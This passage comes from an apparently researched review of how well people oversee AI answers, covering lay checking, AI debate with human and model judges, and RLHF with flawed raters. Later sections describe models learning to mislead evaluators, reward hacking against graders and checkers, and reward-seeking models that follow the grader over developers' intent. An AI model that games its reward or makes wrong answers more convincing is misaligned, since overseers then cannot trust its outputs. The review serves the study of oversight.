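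In 40 of the 72 successes, people found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the right answer from them. Those 40 make up about one in five of the model's wrong answers. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the conversation, despite having got the question wrong earlier. The other 12 involved things like a slip in entering the answer, outside knowledge or apparent luck. A newer model that contradicts itself less often would give people fewer clues.

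Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people would defer less if they first saw the case for each side. Half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before questioning it. This group finished with 73% accuracy, against 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly in the planned tests.

In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), with no corresponding loss when it was right. This result is promising but needs a planned test. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar benefit with weak language models as judges. However, reading both arguments made people's probability estimates somewhat worse overall, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to lower confidence in a model that was usually right.

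The researchers also tried to get GPT-3.5 to copy each participant's way of asking questions on a new set of problems. The best participant's conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. These were long exchanges that prompted the model to reconsider its first answer, so the gain may have come from letting it reason for longer.

### When checking beats deferring

Suppose an AI is right on a share p of questions, and people correct a share c of its wrong answers but overturn a share r of its right ones. Checking then adds (1 − p) × c to the AI's accuracy and subtracts p × r, so it beats deferring to the AI only if p is below c ÷ (c + r). In the first experiment, c was about 37.5% and r about 18%, so the threshold was about 68%. Checking therefore lowered accuracy in that experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, but at the same rates it would have raised the accuracy of an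 AI that was right 60% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time while still correcting 37.5% of its errors, people could overturn no more than about 2% of its right answers.

Checking may still be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy, if a wrong answer could injure a patient and a needless rejection only causes a delay. A reviewer who always defers to the AI accepts every wrong answer and shows no discernment, while participants in the first experiment had a discernment of about 20 points. A reviewer might also pass doubtful answers to an expert instead of overruling them, so that a mistaken objection only takes up the expert's time.

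The two-option format made wrong answers unusually easy to correct, because rejecting one left only the right answer. Someone who spots a flaw in an open-ended answer may still not know the right one.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

People in the first experiment had only the model's output to rely on. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task reliably. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-option questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. A few had experience in medicine or law, but this made no detectable difference to their results.

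For each question, participants did the following:

1. They gave a probability for each option.
2. They read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and gave new probabilities.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave final probabilities.

About half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those without the questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .19). Both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always deferring to GPT-4.

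People given guidance moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the unguided group did when it was right, but about as much when it was wrong. The guidance seems to have made them more hesitant without helping them resist wrong answers. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance were significantly less accurate (72% against 74%). That gap was absent among the 39 who took part later, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer and slightly different instructions. Because there were fewer of them and several things had changed at once, it is unclear whether the bonus made the difference.

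Much of the guidance was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 28 of its 72 suggestions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. For Lojban, they judged only 4 of 18 likely to do so. The result is weak evidence against AI guidance in general, since a better model might suggest more useful things to check.

On average, people put more probability on the correct option after doing research. But research also raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong, even among people offered a bonus for being right. This resembles the finding that searching online can make false news more believable, although these participants had far more time and were judging expert questions.

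### Ten people without AI

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the answers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment (89.6% and 87.5%), and two scored lower than nearly all of them (50% and 58.3%).

Ten people are too few to show whether GPT-4's answers helped or hurt. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval for their average is roughly 64% to 82%. The researchers also recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its members may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The two top scores show that some people could do very well on these questions without AI, but they don't show that those people would have done worse with it.

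The more informative difference is in the spread of scores, which had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points among people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance and 6 among those with guidance. If each person had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread without guidance suggests that those people tended to get the same questions right and wrong, so a majority vote would probably help little.

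The researchers trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on recordings of how the two top scorers had done their research, but this did not make it more accurate than asking it directly.

### True details in a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that people expected GPT-4 to be right and became more confident in its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. One Lojban question shows how this could happen. It asked which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Option A was *ca lo mronunsla mi lo ka klaku ku po'o kakne*. Option B was the same except that it had *krixa* in place of *klaku*.

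GPT-4 translated the sentences piece by piece and chose A, because *klaku* means to weep and *krixa* means to scream. A Lojban word list distributed by Debian, a free software project, supports this choice, defining *klaku* as weeping or crying tears and *krixa* as crying out or yelling. The options differ only in these two words, so looking them up is enough to answer the question.

GPT-4's guidance put those two words first, but it also suggested checking that *ca lo mronunsla mi* means "At the funeral, I" and that the closing words mean "can only". Both options contain these phrases, so confirming them gives no reason to prefer A to B, although it may make GPT-4 seem more reliable.

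In a hypothetical version of this question, GPT-4 is wrong. Both options use *klaku* and differ only in the position of *po'o* ("only"). One means "I could only cry" and the other "only I could cry". GPT-4 wrongly picks the second and explains it by translating every other word correctly. Someone who knows no Lojban looks up "funeral", "cry" and "able", finds that GPT-4 was right about all three, and concludes that it knows the language, although none of these checks tested the position of *po'o*.

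Bayes' rule says how much a finding should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if the AI is right ÷ chance of the finding if it is wrong).

A person who knows that the AI is right 75% of the time starts with odds of 3 to 1 that its answer is correct. If both options contain the word for "cry", checking that word's translation will confirm it whichever option is correct, so the result should not change the odds. If the person instead multiplies the odds by 1.5 after each of three such confirmations, their confidence rises from 75% to 91%. They can avoid this error by asking before each search what they would expect to find if the AI were wrong.

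Expert reviews of AI arguments show how often true details accompany wrong conclusions. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write arguments for both answers to 113 questions, so half the arguments defended the wrong answer. Experts then checked every sentence.

| Subject | Sentences | No problem found | Reviewers disagreed | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
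| Contract law | 268 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

In surgery, both reviewers recognised an error in only a quarter of the sentences. Even if all of those sentences were in arguments for wrong answers, and the arguments on each side were about equally long, roughly half of the sentences in the misleading arguments would have no such error. Someone who checks a few sentences and finds them accurate has therefore learned little about whether the conclusion is right.

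Confirmation bias may not fully explain the results of the second experiment. Web pages may also have been misleading or hard for a non-expert to interpret on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case an unbiased person could also have become more confident in the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without the AI's answer, then compare their confidence in its mistakes. The group of ten was too small for this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

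If the problem is that people see the AI's verdict before they judge, one remedy is to show them the evidence without the verdict, as Google DeepMind did. But Recchia and colleagues point out that reviewers can often guess the verdict. For example, someone judging whether a powerful model is safe may know that the model's own answer is yes, and may already be inclined to believe it.

### Doctors checking medical answers

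Experts can also accept many wrong answers. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, doctors reviewed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, which the researchers had chosen so that 80% of the answers were wrong. The doctors could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On the 222 questions with the most reliable reference labels, individual doctors accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the flawed ones, a discernment of about 36 points.

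Partway through, the researchers told the doctors that the model was right on only 20% of these questions. One doctor, who reviewed the whole set, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The other nine, who shared the second review of each question, showed no detectable change, agreeing with the model 54% of the time both before and after the warning. Some official answers may have been wrong or have reflected American rather than British practice. The doctors also saw different questions before and after the warning, so the warning may not fully explain the first doctor's improvement.

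## Lay judges of debates between AI systems

Someone who questions a single AI has to find its mistakes alone. Debate adds a second AI that tries to expose them, on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Developers could use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, but the experiments with human judges measure only how often the judge picks the right side.

### Stories that the judge could not read

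The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to answer a two-option question about a long text, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. Workers sometimes saw the text alone, sometimes with short extracts chosen to support each answer, and sometimes with both the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

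The two arguments did not respond to each other, which may have been the problem. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time. This difference could easily be due to chance.

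Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read all of it and reveal short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters. The table shows how often judges in these two studies chose the right answer.

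| Judges and experts | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging human experts (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges were relatively accurate with GPT-4 as a consultant in 2023, partly because it was bad at lying. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Skilled human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of judges' mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote that evidence.

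Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for their persuasiveness. This raised AI judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, as the theory predicts. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

These results depend heavily on hiding the text from the judges. When judges could look at the story, extracts helped and arguments did not, so much of debate's benefit may come from finding the relevant passages. The software's check on quotes was also essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic with AI judges that could see the whole problem, and debate helped much less.

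### People who started with the wrong idea

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who often had an opinion before the debate, unlike the judges of the science fiction stories. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, was accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 judgments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, and had no hidden text to quote.

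The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each one, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements to match. The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that reliably flies faster than sound. Someone who believes this will probably also believe that the United States funded research into supersonic airliners in the 1970s and gave up because they were not viable. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.

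Each participant worked alone and could not look anything up:

1. They chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they started with a correct or a mistaken belief.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a three-round debate about the specific statements, with up to 100 words per turn, or questioned a single consultant for three rounds.
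4. They answered an attention check, chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to start with a mistaken general belief, so that each group would have enough people whom a debate could help and enough whom it could mislead. Where participants with either the right or the wrong belief were too common, the researchers removed some of them at random.

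In the supersonic debate, the debater for the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. In the same round, before seeing this argument, its opponent wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rules required each debater to keep to its general statement, so the debater for the false statement had to deny an achievement that was probably covered in the model's training data.

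The table gives the results for people who judged alone. The counts in the last two columns follow from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
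| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 of 19 | 11 of 29 |
| Mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Debate corrected 35% of the wrong answers and overturned only 11% of the right ones. Guessing again might also have produced some improvement, because the debate group started below 50%, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at similar rates. Consultancy changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate, as one would expect if people tended to follow a consultant who was wrong half the time. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did (58 to 68).

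### Better than a coin toss?

An improvement from 41.3% does not establish that people ended up better than chance. After the debate, 53 of the 92 participants were right. The standard error is

√(0.576 × 0.424 ÷ 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. A fair coin would land at least this far from an even split about one time in six. On this group alone, the final verdicts were not reliably better than tossing a coin.

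People in two other groups in the same project also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, but neither gain was significant by itself. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) afterwards. The interval for the combined accuracy after the debate is about 53% to 64%, which excludes 50%. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but ten points is a better estimate of the gain than the 16 points in the single-judge experiment.

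The comparison with consultancy is less secure. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval from about −6 to 24. Accuracy rose 19 points more in the debate group (about 2 to 36), a larger difference because the consultancy group had started ten points ahead. The consultancy group included more people with correct general beliefs, but weighting people with correct and incorrect beliefs equally would reduce its starting lead by only about two points. Debate and consultancy were tested in separate experiments with different rates of pay, so their participants may have differed in other ways.

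Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about another specific question after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might then judge a claim about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, but accuracy on the second question was not reliably better than chance either.

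The questions were also easier to settle than many that an AI supervisor would face, and no subject experts checked the statements. At least one label is debatable. The researchers labeled as true the statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether it is true depends on whether printed tissue or a miniature organ counts as an organ.

### Voting, discussion and confidence

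To test voting, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the experiments, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and counted their individual answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

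This is roughly what voting should achieve, since three independent people who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. The advantage of weighting the votes is only two groups out of 72, so it could easily be luck.

Voting helped much less in groups where most members began with a false general belief. In those 36 groups, the majority's answer was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% afterwards, so it was still usually wrong. In the other 36 groups, the majority's answer was right 66.7% of the time before the debate and 83.3% afterwards.

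Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. The 127 people in the first discussion experiment talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a researcher who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The other 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and their confidence also rose.

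Judges' confidence straight after a debate was still somewhat informative about whether they were right. In the single-judge and discussion experiments, people were right in 61.3% of all judgments, 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgments met the stricter cut-off. A developer who used it would have to send nearly three quarters of cases to someone else, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

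Khan and colleagues got a much better trade-off between accuracy and the share of judgments kept. With a 75% cut-off, they kept 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were right. Their judges had been selected after training and could rely on genuine quotes from the story, whereas participants in the Carro study had to decide which of two unsupported accounts sounded right.

### Controversial claims about COVID-19

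People may resist correction more strongly on subjects they care about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which were given relevant sources to cite. The judges could ask them questions between rounds.

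Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. After debate, judges with mainstream views and sceptics were about equally accurate, at 71.1% and 69.0%. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

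The effect of debate is about as large as the combined result from the Carro experiments, although the subjects, sources and debaters were different. This makes it more believable that reading both sides does help people somewhat.

Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the consultant and the judge were each right or wrong. Adding these up shows how strongly people followed the consultant.

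| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

When the consultant was wrong, judges accepted its answer 63% of the time. In debate, where one side was always wrong, they accepted the wrong side's answer 30% of the time. Judges were overconfident in both settings, but less so in debate.

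### AI models as judges

Replacing the human judge with an AI model would make debate far cheaper. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates that people had read. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers didn't give them a starting belief. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
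| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so debate could mislead them more often than it could inform them. Even so, the five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell, ended up much more accurate than the human judges. The order of the arguments also strongly affected the three least accurate models, all of them small. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

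The researchers then told the models to adopt a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was correct (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was mistaken (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases. These results are hard to interpret because each model was told to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the mistaken belief may have been following the first part of that instruction.

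By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates better when it imitated their participants' backgrounds and beliefs. Its accuracy was up to 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without a persona. Such instructions therefore do not have a consistent effect.

Panels of AI judges brought little improvement. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two of which shared the same assigned belief, did not gain significantly from voting after a debate, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, though the judges' different personas may also have contributed.

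*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports more encouraging results from a different kind of test. One AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. A second AI, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

| | Carro and colleagues | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
|---|---|---|
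| Question for the judge | Which of two factual statements is true? | Is this solution correct? |
| Who chooses the sides | The researchers | The AI systems |
| How the judge can check | Against what it already knows | By working through the code or puzzle |
| Comparison | Consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time | Consultant defending its own solution |

Macro-F1 was 7 to 16 points higher than under open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and did not change detectably for the other two. This measure combines how many correct and incorrect solutions the judge recognises with how often its verdicts are right, and gives both kinds of solution equal weight. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions, with little change in how many correct ones it rejected.

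The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, neither condition held. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

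Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come just from using more computing power. A single critique may therefore be enough when the judge can verify it. Judges often can't verify critiques about unfamiliar facts, which may be why the two studies had such different results.

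### Against an AI that chooses its own answer

None of these studies shows that debate beats open consultancy with human judges. Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all compared debate with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This keeps the two methods comparable, since one side of a debate always argues for the wrong answer. But Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that debate's advantage appeared in this setting. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, and it will usually be right far more than half the time.

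The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this could matter. If people responded to a freely chosen answer as they did to an assigned one, and the AI were right on a share q of the questions, their accuracy would be

84% × q + 37% × (1 − q).

Consultancy would match the 70% accuracy that people reached with debate if the AI were right about 70% of the time, and would exceed it if the AI were right more often. The same calculation for the human experts in the Michael study gives a break-even point of about 86%.

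Overall accuracy can hide the benefit of debate, however. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. At the rates above, people questioning it as a consultant would accept about 6 of the 10 wrong answers and reject about 14 of the right ones. If debate kept them 70% accurate whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, they would accept only 3 wrong answers but reject 27 right ones. They would therefore accept fewer wrong answers with debate, even though their overall accuracy would be lower. Real behaviour could differ, since people may trust an AI more when they know it is usually right, and the mistakes it makes on its own may be harder to spot than the ones researchers assign to it.

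Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off with AI judges. When one debater chose its own answer and the other had to oppose it, judges followed the first debater less often than they followed a consultant that chose its own answer and argued unopposed. Judges in these debates were slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right, but they were also less likely to endorse it when it was wrong.

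The experiments with people that come closest to debate had mixed results. Reading arguments for both answers seemed to help participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues correct GPT-3.5's mistakes, but seeing two opposite verdicts did not help Google DeepMind's raters. Neither experiment let the two sides answer each other.

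## What happens when a model is trained on human approval

In most experiments with human judges, people judge fixed material, such as a set of headlines, and researchers measure their error rate. In RLHF, the judgments also change the system that people are judging, because training favours the kinds of answers that raters approve. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common. A false acceptance rate measured before training may therefore be too low afterwards, even if the raters are just as careful.

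### Two ways to raise approval

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 75% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts on average 67.5 right ones and 7.5 wrong ones. The judge therefore approves 75% of the answers, and 90% of those are right.

Training can raise approval by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. The last two columns of the table show an extreme case of each.

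| Per 100 answers | Before training | Model becomes more accurate | Wrong answers become more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers produced | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| Right answers accepted | 67.5 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Approval | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 90% | 100% | 75% |

In the last column, the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers, so approval rises to 90% although the model is no more accurate than before. A quarter of the accepted answers are now wrong, up from a tenth. A developer who assumed that the judge's error rates had stayed the same would conclude from the 90% approval that the model was now always right.

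With q as the share of answers that are right, a as the acceptance rate for right answers and f as the false acceptance rate,

approval = q × a + (1 − q) × f.

Replacing one wrong answer in 100 with a right one raises approval by a − f, or 0.6 percentage points at the start of this example. This difference is the judge's discernment, so discernment determines how strongly training favours right answers. Once the judge accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, discernment is zero and training no longer favours right answers.

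Training with a flawed judge can still make a model more accurate. If training only removed the answers the judge rejects, 90% of the remaining answers in this example would be right, up from 75%. The danger is that training also changes the wrong answers so that the judge accepts more of them.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

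In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. They were experienced programmers, so they were not laypeople. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

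The training signal came from sources other than these evaluators. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They did this to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

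| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Implied change in wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Implied change in right answers accepted, per 100 answers | −5 | +1 | 0 |

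True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. If we assume accuracy did not change at all, the last two rows follow from the first two. Accepting one more answer raises approval whether the answer is right or wrong, but the error rate rises if it is wrong and falls if it is right. Under that assumption, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers, much as in the last column of the worked example.

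Careless judging does not seem to explain the rise in false acceptance. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise was not caused by a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer.

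They also trained models using the true answers as the reward. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase.

### A disputed training set-up

The reading experiment had a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, and in nearly nine cases out of ten that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore do little to make the model more accurate.

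Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the original language model with a newer one, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the model or instructions mattered too.

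Wen's team told the critics that it had deliberately limited the information, because real raters often lack time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in the earlier debate experiments also could not see the story, but at least had quotes that software had verified. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

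The criticism seems right about the size of the effect in the reading task. The results are better evidence of what happens when the reward has almost no connection to truth, as may still happen when a layperson rates an answer about an unfamiliar subject. The rerun shows that accuracy can rise under a better set-up, but because it had no human evaluators, it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers become more convincing. The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism, although the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

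The size of this effect in current models is unknown. The models tested had about seven billion parameters each and were far weaker than current ones. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so making them convincing gains it less approval, but the errors that remain may be harder to notice. Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators on ten practice items and dropped the weakest evaluators, but did not compare people of different ability, vary the time limits, or test tools that find evidence for the evaluator. Google DeepMind found that quoted evidence could help new raters, but tested this on a fixed set of sentences, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last if a model were trained on those raters' verdicts.

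### Errors that recur across questions

In other training experiments, too, ratings improved faster than the answers did. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while misleading language, such as unverified claims, became more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used AI graders that checked answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that a weak grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that a reference panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. A stronger grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time before training, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

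These results are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. How much reward hacking occurs depends on more than the error rate. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this with a very small model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, an automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The experiment kept the number of errors the same but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

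Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5% after training, and the model's true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer becomes less likely everywhere each time the checker rejects it on one problem, and more likely each time the checker accepts it.

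The 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it does not establish an increase over the starting level. With a larger learning rate, which changes the model more at each step, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The shared error led to more reward hacking than the isolated ones at every learning rate that kept training stable, though at some learning rates even the isolated errors became more common.

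If human raters work the same way, occasional lapses of attention should do less damage than a tendency that affects every subject, such as trusting fluent writing. This is an inference from arithmetic problems and an automatic checker, but it gives developers a reason to look at which mistakes raters share as well as how many they make. Li and colleagues found that two corrections to the checker could remove the same number of errors yet lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

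### Models that side with their grader

A model can learn to give answers that earn approval without representing the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the narrower case in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

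The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict:

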